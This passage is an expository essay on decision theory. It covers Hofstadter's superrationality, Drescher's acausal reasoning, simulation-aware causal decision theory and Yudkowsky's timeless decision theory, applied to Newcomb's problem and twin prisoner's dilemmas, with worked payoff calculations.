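The experiment showed that Hofstadter's friends were not superrational, but it could not show that superrational players would be wrong to cooperate with one another. It does show how much cooperating can cost when the other players are not superrational. If one cooperator had defected and everyone else's answer had stayed the same, that player would have received $39 instead of $15.

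Cooperating can be the better choice even if only some of the twenty players reason alike. Suppose *k* of the other nineteen will choose as one player does, and the rest choose independently, with *c* of them cooperating. She gets 3*k* + 3*c* if she cooperates and 19 + 4*c* if she defects, so cooperating is better when 3*k* is greater than 19 + *c*. She needs seven others who reason as she does if all the independent players defect, and ten if they all cooperate, because defecting gains her more against players who cooperate.

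Reasoning alike can also spread distrust. The mathematician Bob Wolf considered Hofstadter's game a paradox with no rational solution, but still insisted on defecting. He invented another game in which each of twenty people can press a button to get $100 for certain. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is worth more only if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%. If they act independently, each must be at least 89% likely to refrain. A player who notices a slight doubt in herself has to suppose that the others feel it too, which gives her a much better reason to doubt. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and he thought clever people would give in to it faster than slow ones.

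### "I am just me"

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks arguments of this kind rest on a mistake he had spotted as a boy. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, recalls his mother asking "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He silently answered, "I am not everybody; I am just me." His behaviour wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he saw no reason to care what would happen if it did. He thinks Kant made the same mistake with the categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on a maxim one could will to be a universal law. Sidney Nagel, one of the fourteen defectors, had lost a night's sleep over a similar thought. He wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since nothing he did would affect what anybody else did.

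Binmore's mother asked what would happen if everyone did the same, whereas Hofstadter claims that everyone *will*, so the game theorist needs a more precise objection to his argument. Symmetry shows that the players' choices will match, but it doesn't show that one player's choice causes the others, or which choice they will all make. If defection is rational, rational players will all defect, and ending up with $19 each doesn't reveal an error in their reasoning. The comparison with arithmetic supports the game theorist. The schoolgirl can be confident that the boy will write down the correct answer, but she doesn't arrive at 39 by asking which number it would be best for both of them to write.

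Hofstadter partly anticipates this. After telling the reader to pick between all C's and all D's, he immediately adds that "take your pick" is misleading, because logic compels the answer. But cooperation follows only if comparing $57 with $19 is the right way to evaluate the options. The game theorist denies this and compares payoffs while holding the other players' choices fixed. That comparison is also odd, since it gives weight to a lone defector's $95, which nobody can get if the players really are alike. To make his case, Hofstadter needed to explain how "if I were to cooperate, they would too" can be true when the players have no influence on each other.

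### Drescher: acting for the sake of what one cannot cause

The philosopher John Leslie (1991) wrote of "quasi-causing" what one's double does. He imagines a chooser who has faced Newcomb's boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could, and has always found a note in the opaque box with a correct prediction of his choice. After so many trials, it would be hard to justify treating the box's contents as unrelated to his next choice.

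The computer scientist Gary Drescher gave a fuller account in *Good and Real* (2006). He argues that it can be sensible to act for the sake of something that the act entails but does not cause. In a 2009 talk, published online as *Transcript*, he sets out the argument in steps, beginning with a simulation of a deterministic world in which an agent has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program determines from the start that the agent will go towards the fruit, but the agent goes there because it works out what would happen if it went the other way. Its choice is a real computation, just as adding up a column of numbers is a real computation even though the total is already determined.

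Next, Drescher defines a property P that the universe either had or lacked a billion years ago. It had P if the laws of physics, applied to its total state at that time, imply that his right hand is up now. Suppose that, on a whim, he wants the universe to have had P. In a deterministic world, he only has to raise his hand, and the universe will turn out to have had P all along. He hasn't changed the past or caused anything in it. But if he had kept his hand down because nobody can change the past, he would have passed up something he wanted and could have had.

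In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on a property of this kind. The predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the world and calculates from it what the chooser will do. If she takes only box B, the world at the time of the snapshot must have been one that would lead her to do so, and so the predictor will have put the million in the box. In the prisoner's dilemma, Drescher supposes that both players solve the same problem correctly, so if one concludes that she should cooperate, the other will reach the same conclusion. Each can therefore cooperate for the sake of the other's cooperation. He thinks the same reasoning could apply when the person I help is not the person who helps me, and even when I already know that I have been helped.

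Drescher applies this reasoning even to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates the chooser seeing a million in the larger box, and puts the money there only if the simulated chooser leaves the thousand behind. Drescher holds that someone who sees the million should still leave the thousand, because if she were to take both, the million would not have been there. He concedes that he can't make this convincing in a short talk, but points out that people who disagree never see the million.

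The hand-raising example is persuasive partly because Drescher defined P in terms of the hand. It is harder to say which other facts follow from a choice in the relevant sense. Like the million, the chewing-gum gene is in place before the act and correlated with it, so the theory needs a relation that connects one-boxing with the million but not chewing with the gene. Drescher told his audience that he had no precise theory of this relation, and he described the one in his book as a modified form of evidentialism. He also knew of no satisfactory way to extend the argument to players who are not perfectly rational. He hoped that Yudkowsky and his colleagues were converging on something more rigorous, though he later criticised timeless decision theory too.

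### Perhaps I am the simulation

A causal theorist who wants the million has a less radical option. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a simulation so exact that the simulated chooser cannot tell she is in one. Anyone facing the boxes should then wonder whether she is the simulation. If she is, the predictor has not yet filled box B, and her choice will determine whether it puts the million in. The online discussion *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* stresses that this requires no backward causation, because the simulated choice comes before the forecast and influences it in the ordinary way.

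Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace the argument back to Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006, and examine how far it extends. Let *σ* be the chooser's probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares only about the money that the real chooser takes home. Then

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 1,000,000*σ* − 1,000(1 − *σ*)

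If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing is better by $499,500. It is better whenever *σ* is above 1/1001, so a slight suspicion is enough.

The size of *σ* matters more when box A holds a larger sum. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy as one that tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills box B with probability one half. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the chooser and fills box B or leaves it empty according to the simulated choice. "Halfers" say that the chooser learns nothing about the coin from facing the boxes, since she would face them either way. They split the 50% probability of tails equally between the simulated and the real chooser, which makes *σ* 1/4. "Thirders" give equal weight to her three possible positions (heads and real, tails and real, tails and simulated), which makes *σ* 1/3.

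If box A holds $400,000, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000 to someone planning before the coin toss. The thirder agrees that one-boxing is better, but the halfer calculates that it is worse by $50,000 and takes both boxes. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when all the correlations come from exact copies, a causal agent with thirder probabilities can always endorse the policy that was best in advance.

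The argument depends on what the simulated chooser wants. Suppose she cares only about herself, and the predictor will shut her down as soon as she has chosen. She then gains nothing by filling a box for somebody else, so the first term of the formula disappears, leaving −1,000(1 − *σ*). A selfish causal agent therefore takes both boxes unless she is certain that she is the simulation.

The twin prisoner's dilemma poses the same difficulty. Each twin wants money for herself and gets more by defecting whichever twin she is, so being unsure which one she is gives her no reason to cooperate. She would have a reason if both twins cared only about the first twin's payoff. If she thought she was equally likely to be either twin and expected the other to cooperate, she would reason that cooperating loses the first twin 2 if she is that twin and gains the first twin 3 if she is the other, an average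 gain of 0.5. But this reasoning can fail if each twin can tell which one she is, as in an example from Cooper and colleagues where the twins can look down and see that their shoes are different colours.

The argument also doesn't apply if the predictor reads the chooser's genes or goes by how similar people have chosen, instead of running a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the prediction anyway, on the principle that anything certain to act as she does should count as a copy of her. This rescues the calculation but loses much of the argument's appeal, because it is much stranger to wonder whether one is a prediction in a genetic report than to wonder whether one is a simulation, which is reasonable.

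The mathematical results are mixed too. Cooper and colleagues show that if the behaviour of the predictor or the twin varies smoothly with the agent's own probabilities of acting, some beliefs about who and where she is make the best advance policy acceptable to a causal agent. If the behaviour can jump, they prove that in some problems no reasonable beliefs will do this. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of her that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise.

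A policy can also be acceptable to a causal agent without being the one she settles on. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a variant of the prisoner's dilemma against a twin whose choices follow hers only loosely, and she models the twin as consulting several simulations of her. Three policies are then stable, meaning that if she expects to follow one of them, she sees no gain in departing from it. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is her best possible policy, worth about 2.19. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the lowest value of any policy open to her.

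Cooper and colleagues also note that, under this repair, an agent who might be the simulation influences either the forecast or her own physical choice, but never both, whereas in Drescher's account a single decision settles both. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory takes the second approach, using a causal graph in which the forecast and the act both depend on one computation. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) describes the theory as inspired by superrationality.

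## How timeless decision theory works

Timeless decision theory (TDT), like causal decision theory, evaluates a choice by intervening on a causal graph, but it intervenes on a different node. A causal agent sets the node for her own physical act and works out what follows. A timeless agent sets the output of the computation that produces the act, which also sets whatever else depends on that output, such as the choice of a simulation or a copy. Yudkowsky meant the theory for AI that can rewrite its own code, since such a program would keep a decision procedure only if it had no reason to replace it. He introduces the new node with an example that involves no choice.

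### Two calculators

In a thought experiment, one calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. At five o'clock on Tuesday, both will multiply 678 by 987 and display the result. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected every transistor in both machines and found that they work, but you have not done the multiplication yourself. Someone you trust tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%. How likely is it that both displays will show 669,186?

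The answer is 50%, because two working calculators must show the same product. But an ordinary causal graph gives 25%. Causal graphs assume the Markov condition, which implies that if you know everything that causes two events, and neither event influences the other, then learning about one tells you nothing more about the other.

When two events are correlated because they share a cause, knowing that cause usually makes them independent. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. In each place, a colleague rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. A high total in Mongolia is evidence of a high total on Neptune, because both slips carry the same number. Once you have read one of the slips, learning the total in Mongolia gives you no further evidence about the total on Neptune.

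The calculators may have a common cause too, such as the factory that built them, but you have already inspected everything the factory contributed. The ordinary graph therefore treats the two displays like two separate coin tosses:

| | Ordinary graph | Graph with a logical node |
|---|---|---|
| Both show 669,186 | 25% | 50% |
| Both show 669,168 | 25% | 50% |
| The displays differ | 50% | 0% |

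Yudkowsky uses bets to show what is wrong with the middle column. One ticket pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168. Someone who believed the ordinary graph would value it at $25, but it is worthless. Another ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *or* Neptune shows 669,168. The same person would turn it down, thinking it had a 75% chance of paying, when it is certain to pay.

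The repair is to add a variable for the unknown product, with an arrow to each display. This is a logical node. It has two possible values, each with a probability of 50%, and each value fixes both displays, so

P(both show 669,186) = 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 0.5

where the ordinary graph had 0.5 × 0.5.

Altair points out that treating the two displays as a single variable would leave no room for a fault in one of the machines. His version of the example also rules out a shared history by placing the machines in two civilisations that have had no contact for thousands of years. Mayan engineers multiply two six-digit numbers with cords and pegs, while mapmakers in Song Dynasty China multiply the same numbers on an automated abacus. If both devices work, we can still infer the result of one from the result of the other.

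Evidence can travel up to a logical node as well as down from it. In Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), three slightly unreliable calculators multiply 123 by 456. Two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086. If you thought these two answers equally likely beforehand, and each machine shows the right one 99% of the time, you should now be 99% sure of 56,088 and expect a fourth machine to show it too.

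Some statisticians would object that 678 × 987 is a fixed number, so that it makes no sense to give it a probability. Yudkowsky replies by offering them two gambles. In the first, someone shoots you if the answer is 669,186. In the second, someone shoots you unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. Anyone who has not done the sum should choose the first, which means treating its risk as about 50% and certainly as less than the 94% risk of the second. (As it happens, 669,186 is the right answer and the first gamble is fatal, but that is no criticism of someone who couldn't have known.)

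He adds that the node represents somebody's ignorance, not a physical influence of numbers on calculator screens. That ignorance follows the same rules as ignorance about an ordinary cause. An agent who knew all the logical consequences of her beliefs would not need the node.

He also distinguishes computations from algorithms. An algorithm, such as "Multiply by X", is a template whose output depends on its inputs. Filling in the inputs, such as 678 and 987, gives a computation, which has the same output wherever it runs. Logical nodes represent computations.

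### Andy's graph

TDT also treats the agent's own decision as the output of a computation. This matters when the computation runs in more than one place, as in Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem with an agent called Andy. Andy's mind runs on a computer, so the predictor can copy it exactly. At seven in the morning, the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, then runs the copy. The copy hears a recorded announcement that the predictor has already either filled box B or left it empty, and then chooses. The predictor fills box B if the copy took only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. At eight, the original Andy hears the same announcement, which is now true, and chooses.

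Laid out as a table, with a row for the payoff, the graph looks like this:

| Node | Arrows lead into it from |
|---|---|
| Andy's state at 7 AM | – |
| Output of Andy's computation (the logical node) | – |
| The simulation's choice | Andy's state at 7 AM, the logical node |
| Andy's choice at 8 AM | Andy's state at 7 AM, the logical node |
| Contents of box B | The simulation's choice |
| Andy's payoff | Contents of box B, Andy's choice at 8 AM |

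Andy's state at seven determines which computation he will run, while the logical node represents that computation's output. An observer could examine every detail of Andy's state without knowing the output, just as you could examine every transistor in a calculator without knowing the product it will display.

So far the graph only assigns probabilities, so a causal theorist can use it without accepting TDT, and needs something like it to predict other people. Suppose Bob, a causal theorist, has watched the predictor play a thousand games without a mistake. When he sees a player take only box B, he confidently expects it to contain a million dollars. But on his own turn, he reasons that his choice can have no connection with what the box contains. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should model himself differently from the thousand players before him. If the predictor has simulated Bob, then Bob is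 also imagining that one computation could give two different outputs, as if two working calculators could disagree about the same sum.

Bob's method can lose him money on top of the million he misses. Suppose the predictor has filled box B in 63 games out of 100, and Bob assumes the same rate for his own game. He is now given a third option of taking both boxes and also staking $100 on a bet that returns $500 if box B is full. He calculates that the bet gains him $215 on average. But if he takes both boxes, an accurate predictor will have left box B empty, and he loses his stake. To avoid this, he has to know what he will choose, and correct the 63% accordingly, before he works out what to choose.

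Bob can answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that he is asking what his act would bring about, not predicting what will happen. A timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds, because a deterministic computation has only one output and she considers alternatives that it will not produce. Yudkowsky replies that she does not yet know which of her alternatives are impossible, whereas Bob can see the contradiction in his. Philosophers have since questioned whether such suppositions make sense at all.

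### The procedure step by step

A timeless agent decides as follows.

1. She draws a causal graph with a logical node for each relevant computation whose output she does not know. One of them is the computation she is running at that moment to reach her decision.
2. She conditions on what she knows, including the starting state of that computation.
3. She performs surgery on the logical node for her own decision, setting it to one of the acts open to her.
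4. She recalculates everything downstream, including the choices of all her instances, the forecasts that depend on them and whatever follows from those, and works out the expected utility.
5. She repeats the last two steps for each of the other acts, and outputs the act with the highest figure.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* compresses this into one line. In the notation used above for the two older theories, it tells the agent to choose the act *a* with the highest value of

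T(*a*) = Σ u(*o*) · P(this computation yields *a* □→ *o* | rest of universe)

The boxed arrow stands for the counterfactual "if this computation were to yield *a*, then *o* would happen." The agent evaluates it by surgery on the logical node. "Rest of universe" covers everything else she takes as given. CDT's formula had P(*o* | do(*a*)) in the same place, and the only change is that the agent now supposes that a computation has a certain output instead of supposing that a body makes a certain movement.

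The second step deals with the causes that made the agent who she is. Andy's upbringing and his mood this morning helped to determine which computation he runs. Once he takes the state of that computation as given, they tell him nothing more about his choice, and only the output remains open. (Conditioning also discards every possible world that the agent's observations have ruled out, which makes trouble for TDT in other problems.)

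In Andy's graph, no arrows lead into the logical node, so surgery has no arrows to cut and setting the node gives the same probabilities as conditioning on it. In 2010 Yudkowsky could therefore describe the procedure as calculating expected utility conditional on the computation's output, although he had spoken of surgery the year before. TDT still differs from EDT because an EDT agent conditions on her physical act, which carries information about its physical causes, such as genes. Conditioning on the logical node gives no information of this kind, since the node has no causes in Andy's graph.

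The phrase "this computation" makes the formula refer to itself. If a program ran itself to determine its output, it would never finish, because the copy it ran would have to do the same. The surgery avoids this by having the program assume its output is *a*, compute the consequences, repeat this for each alternative, and compare the results. For the self-reference, Yudkowsky appeals to the technique Kurt Gödel used to write mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

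### Newcomb's problem and the twins

For Andy the procedure gives two rows:

| Output set to | Simulation takes | Box B holds | Andy takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Box B only" | Box B | $1,000,000 | Box B | $1,000,000 |
| "Both boxes" | Both | $0 | Both | $1,000 |

Andy takes only box B. He does not consider the payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, because no single output makes the simulation choose one way and him the other. A causal agent instead performs the surgery on Andy's choice at eight o'clock. This leaves the simulation's choice unchanged, so the causal agent does consider those two payoffs.

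The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way, with the other twin in place of the simulation. One logical node has an arrow to each twin's choice. If the node's value is "cooperate", both twins cooperate and get 3 each, and if it is "defect", both defect and get 1 each. Since 3 is better than 1, both cooperate, and neither needs a binding device or any concern for the other's welfare.

In the abstract of his monograph, Yudkowsky lists cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma among the theory's results and presents it as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. He never works through the game in the text, where he mentions the dilemma only in a brief comparison with the game he takes from McClennen. The derivation is easy to supply for exact copies, but a full treatment would also have to cover players who are not identical, which is harder.

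The logical node supplies the definite meaning that Hofstadter lacked for "if I were to cooperate, they would too". It also suggests a reply to the objection from arithmetic, that a schoolgirl dividing 507 by 13 does not ask which answer it would be best for every child to write. The twins' shared computation, unlike division, is a procedure for comparing outcomes, so they arrive at its output by asking which output would be best. A game theorist who insists on holding the other player's choice fixed will not accept this, but he now has to explain why he treats the players differently from two calculators doing the same calculation, where he would not hold one display fixed while imagining a different number on the other.

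Altair, who gave a more formal version of the theory in 2013, analyzes the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of unknown type. His graph has a logical node for TDT, with arrows to both players' choices, and another for any other procedure the opponent might follow, with an arrow only to the opponent's choice. Defection then no longer dominates, and the better act depends on how strongly the opponent's choice is correlated with the agent's own. A timeless agent cooperates if the opponent is certain to be running TDT. If the agent has no reason to think the opponent reasons as she does, the usual argument for defecting applies again. She also defects against someone who cooperates unconditionally, since that person will cooperate whatever she does.

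Altair thinks of logical nodes as an addition to CDT and compares them with the node Spohn added for an agent's decision. But Spohn's node represents a state of one person's mind, which can cause both that person's act and a forecast based on reading that state, while a logical node can be upstream of the choices of two people who have never met.

### Solomon's problem

The chewing-gum problem tests whether the theory wins the million in Newcomb's problem for the same reason as EDT, in which case it would also recommend giving up gum. Yudkowsky first asks how gum and abscesses could be correlated among people who think about their decisions. If everybody were a causal agent, everybody who had read the research would chew, with or without the gene, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore imagines that people without the gene are evidential agents, who avoid gum, while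 the gene makes its carriers reason differently and chew.

The graph has one logical node for the evidential way of reasoning and another for the carriers' way. The gene has an arrow to the state of a person's throat. It also has an arrow to the person's choice, because it determines which of the two computations that person runs. It has no arrow to either logical node, because a gene can't affect the output of a fixed computation, just as a factory can't affect the product of 678 and 987. Neither node has an arrow to the gene.

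Louie reasons as carriers do but may not know that he is one. An evidential agent in his place would think that if he avoided gum, he would probably not have the gene. Louie instead supposes that his way of reasoning has the output "avoid gum". In that case all the other carriers avoid gum too, so avoiding it is no longer a sign of good health, and his probability of having the gene does not change. Avoiding gum would only leave his throat less protected.

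Yudkowsky stops there, with what Louie should believe. His abstract reports that TDT gives the causal answer, and the death rates from the original story supply the last step. Let *g* be Louie's probability of having the gene. His chance of dying is then

Chew: 0.89*g* + 0.08(1 − *g*)

Avoid: 0.99*g* + 0.11(1 − *g*)

Chewing lowers Louie's risk by 0.03 + 0.07*g*, which is positive for every *g*. If Louie recognises that he reasons the way carriers do, *g* is 1 and he chews to cut his risk from 99% to 89%.

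The theory thus distinguishes the two problems that the tickle defence treated alike. A timeless agent conditions on her own state, as that defence requires, so in the gum problem she learns nothing new about the gene from her act. In Newcomb's problem her act is still linked to box B, because complete knowledge of Andy at seven o'clock leaves the output uncertain, and the simulation depends on that output. Drescher had been looking for a relation that connects one-boxing with the million but not chewing with the gene, and on this account that relation is a path of arrows leading out of the logical node.

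How convincing this is depends on how we know where the arrows in the causal graph go. In these puzzles they follow from the description, and it is clear enough that a simulation depends on the agent's computation and a gene does not. It would be less clear whether a prediction depends on that computation if the predictor relied on people's faces or genes.

### When the predictor may be running something else

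If Andy is unsure whether the predictor runs his computation, Yudkowsky adds another switch to the graph to select the computation the predictor uses. He says Andy should still take one box if there is a significant probability that the predictor's output is correlated with his own. He doesn't say how high that probability must be, but it can be calculated from the stakes.

Let *q* now be the probability that the predictor runs Andy's computation. Otherwise it does something unrelated to him, and fills box B with probability *b*. Then

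T(one box) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000,000(1 − *q*)*b*

T(both boxes) = 1,000,000(1 − *q*)*b* + 1,000

The terms with *b* cancel, and the difference is 1,000,000*q* − 1,000. Andy should take one box whenever *q* is above 0.001. If *b* is one half, a predictor with *q* at 0.001 is right 50.05% of the time, so this threshold is equivalent to the one from the evidential calculation and from Lewis's replicas.

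This threshold is also very close to the 1/1001 at which a causal agent who suspects she is the simulation will take one box. The two differ slightly because Andy gives up the $1,000 for certain, while the causal agent gives it up only if she is not the simulation.

*q* can be high even if the predictor doesn't imitate Andy neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the story of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose teacher told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the total was 5,050, without doing the ninety-nine additions. A fast computation can produce the same output as a slow one, and if the two provably agree, a single logical node can represent both.

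When the predictor is reliable but not provably right, Yudkowsky instead draws an arrow from Andy's logical node to the prediction and attaches a probability of error to it. The arrow points this way, he argues, because the predictor would change its model of Andy if Andy's computation were different, but changing the model would not affect Andy. He admits that this is rather ad hoc. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, the method gives the same calculation for Newcomb's problem as evidential decision theory.

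### Same computation, same inputs

A single logical node can determine the choices of several instances only if they run the same algorithm on the same inputs. The instances must therefore share an epistemic state. If twins know different things, they run the same algorithm on different inputs, and their choices are no longer logically guaranteed to match.

A small difference between the simulations and the real situation may not matter. Yudkowsky imagines that Andy's room has green walls, and that the predictor runs a million simulations of him in rooms of every colour but green. If 999 in every thousand take only box B, the predictor can be 99.9% confident that the Andy in the green room will do the same. The colour doesn't affect his decision, provided he doesn't know that green marks the real room. If he did know, he might take both boxes when he saw green and only box B otherwise, and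 the simulations wouldn't reliably predict his choice.

Yudkowsky treats the chewing-gum problem similarly. Mary asks whether chewing gum is best for Mary, and Norman asks whether it is best for Norman. Strictly, these are different computations, but they become the same one if each person replaces the name with "I".

Sometimes a difference between two instances of an agent should affect what each one chooses. A logical node can allow for this if the output they share is a strategy that takes the differing detail as an input. Suppose two instances in separate rooms each win a prize if one presses the left button and the other presses the right. If their rooms are identical and they cannot randomise, they must press the same button and lose. If one room is red and the other blue, both can follow the strategy "left in a red room, right in a blue one" and win.

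This takes more care when the instances want different things. With a red room and a blue room, the twins in the prisoner's dilemma have four possible strategies:

| Shared strategy | Red twin gets | Blue twin gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in either room | 3 | 3 |
| Defect in either room | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate in red, defect in blue | 0 | 5 |
| Defect in red, cooperate in blue | 5 | 0 |

A twin who has not yet looked at her walls, and thinks either colour equally likely, values these strategies at 3, 1, 2.5 and 2.5, so she prefers to cooperate in either room. Once she sees that her room is red, she prefers the last strategy, while her twin prefers the third. If each then acts on her own preference, both defect. They can coordinate only if they rank the strategies using what they both know, and take the colour into account afterwards. Yudkowsky does not state this rule in 2010, and his procedure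 conditions on what the agent knows before it compares any outputs. Updateless decision theory later adopted the rule.

### What the 2010 text leaves out

Yudkowsky describes the informal procedure in two pages of his monograph and applies it only to Newcomb's problem. He says he is delaying the formal algorithm because he wants to add further steps related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer it supposing she had already decided on it. The monograph ends, after a long discussion of free will, without giving the further steps or the algorithm.

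He also offers no method for assigning probabilities to the outputs of computations, and suggests asking a mathematician for now. This omission matters little in the examples above, where the agent compares her possible outputs one at a time and does not need to know how likely each is. It matters more when the outcome depends on another computation whose output she does not know, such as the procedure of an opponent who is not running TDT.

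More fundamentally, causal graphs are poorly suited to mathematical knowledge. If A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, someone who knows that A happened can still learn more about D by finding out whether C happened. But if A logically implies B, B implies C and C implies D, someone who knows that A is true can already conclude that D must be true, so checking C adds nothing. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and leaves separating decision theory from causal graphs to somebody else.

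*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists similar gaps. It gives no general way to draw the graph when one computation depends on another, when two are only loosely correlated, or when one reasons about another without simulating it. Yudkowsky still claims that TDT, properly set up, solves 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he has seen in the literature, but he does not list the problems or show his working.

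A commenter on the post soon gave a case where TDT does worse than CDT. You must submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets nothing. The other programs all run TDT and can read yours, and each is equally likely to face your program or another TDT program. If you submit a CDT program, each of the others averages 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they cooperate, and your program defects and gets 6. If you submit a TDT program, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. A TDT agent would therefore submit a CDT program, and would turn herself into a defector if she had to play in person for high enough stakes.

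Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed reflective consistency only for problems in which the payoff depends on what an agent decides, not on how she decides. In the commenter's game, the other programs respond to how her choice depends on theirs. He also wondered whether those programs might defect against anyone who submitted a causal program, to discourage such submissions. That raises the question of which side gets to set its policy first, which he counted among the theory's open problems.

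Altair comes closer to giving an algorithm. Given a large causal graph, the agent finds the nodes that are results of calculations, groups those that come from the same calculation, and gives each group a logical node as a common parent. She then performs the surgery on the logical node that represents her own decision procedure and maximises expected utility as a causal agent would. The surgery and the maximisation are fully specified, but Altair lists the grouping as an open problem, along with the probabilities for logical nodes and the question of how an agent could obtain a causal graph that includes herself. He knows of no general method for recognising that two physical processes carry out the same calculation, or for saying how strongly their results are correlated when the calculations are only similar.

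## Similar but not identical agents: where the coordination weakens

A timeless agent who knows that her opponent in the prisoner's dilemma is an exact copy cooperates and gets a payoff of 3. Most opponents are not exact copies. Some do not run TDT at all, and she may be unable to tell which ones. Others run something close to it, and it is unclear how close it must be for cooperation to still make sense.

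### Not knowing who is alike

Suppose a share *q* of the agent's possible opponents run TDT exactly as she does, the rest always defect, and nobody can tell which is which. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. If her computation has the output "cooperate", all the timeless agents cooperate, so she gets 3 when she meets one and nothing when she meets a defector. If the output is "defect", everybody defects. Therefore

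T(cooperate) = 3*q*

T(defect) = 1

and she cooperates when *q* is above 1/3. A causal agent in the same population defects, and no other player's choice changes with hers. While the timeless agents cooperate, she averages 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*.

| Share of opponents running TDT | A timeless agent averages | A causal agent averages |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 |

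The causal agent is ahead by 1 + *q* whenever the timeless agents cooperate and level with them when they don't, so no timeless agent does better than it at any value of *q*.

This is awkward for TDT because its supporters like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. The timeless agent's best reply is the one Lewis gave for the two-boxers, that the larger sum was never available to her. If she had defected, the other timeless agents would have defected too, and she would have got 1 instead of 2.7. Both replies are good by the standards of their own theories, but someone who accepts hers can no longer argue for TDT merely by pointing to who ends up with more money.

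When an example of this kind came up in 2009, Yudkowsky replied that the causal agent was doing no better than a piece of cardboard marked "D", which nobody would call rational. He added that the argument needed care, because cardboard marked "take only box B" does better than a causal agent in Newcomb's problem.

The example also shows that switching to TDT doesn't always benefit the agent who switches. Yudkowsky claims in the abstract of his monograph that causal agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems, but this problem is not in that class. If *q* is 0.9 and the other players can't detect the change, a causal agent who switches loses 1.9 a game. Yet players would average 3 if everyone were a timeless agent and only 1 if everyone were a causal agent, so the choice between the two theories is itself rather like a prisoner's dilemma. If newcomers copy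 whoever has been earning most, the causal share will grow until fewer than a third of the players use TDT. The timeless agents will then defect as well, and everyone will get 1.

### How close is close enough?

So far each opponent has either run the agent's exact computation or done something unrelated to it. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that two real agents would hardly ever run exactly the same computation. (FDT is functional decision theory, the successor to TDT that appeared in 2017. The argument applies to both.)

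Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they can only approximate the ideal theory, for example by sampling a few possible outcomes or using rules of thumb. If two players, Ruth and Tom, take slightly different shortcuts, they are running two different computations, which need two logical nodes. Kollin draws an arrow to each from a third node, which represents what the ideal theory would recommend, but draws none between Ruth's node and Tom's. Surgery on Ruth's node therefore leaves Tom's choice unchanged, and by the old dominance argument she should defect.

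Ruth gets a different answer if she conditions on her output instead of performing surgery. The two methods agreed in Andy's graph because no arrow led into his logical node. Here one does, so evidence can travel back up it and down to Tom. Suppose Ruth thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act, and that each player independently follows its recommendation 90% of the time. The probability that they choose alike is then 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, which is above the 71% at which an evidential agent cooperates.

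| Ruth's method | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on her output | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| Surgery on her output | 1.5 | 3 |

Kollin concludes that anyone who wants reliable cooperation between similar agents should use conditional probability. Yudkowsky's 2010 description of TDT could be read as doing this, because it refers to expected utility conditional on the output. But the more a theory relies on conditioning, the harder it is to distinguish from EDT.

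A defender of surgery might answer that Ruth and Tom could be running the same computation. Let *w* be the probability that they are, and suppose that if they are not, Tom cooperates with probability *c* whatever Ruth does. Surgery then favours cooperating when 2*w* exceeds (1 − *w*)(1 + *c*). So *w* has to be above 1/3 if Tom would otherwise defect, and 1/2 if he would otherwise cooperate. Kollin thinks *w* would be far lower, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference separates the nodes.

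Kollin considers three other ways to preserve coordination. First, the prisoner's dilemma may be simple enough for both players to follow the ideal theory exactly, even if they approximate it elsewhere. But Kollin's nodes stand for whole tables of situations and acts, so the players would have to agree exactly on which situations belong in the simple part. Second, there may be an obvious best way to approximate the theory, which both players would find. But a player with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one. Third, each player could act as if she were the ideal theory and so influenced anyone who approximates it. Kollin argues that each would then expect the other to cooperate regardless and try to get away with defecting.

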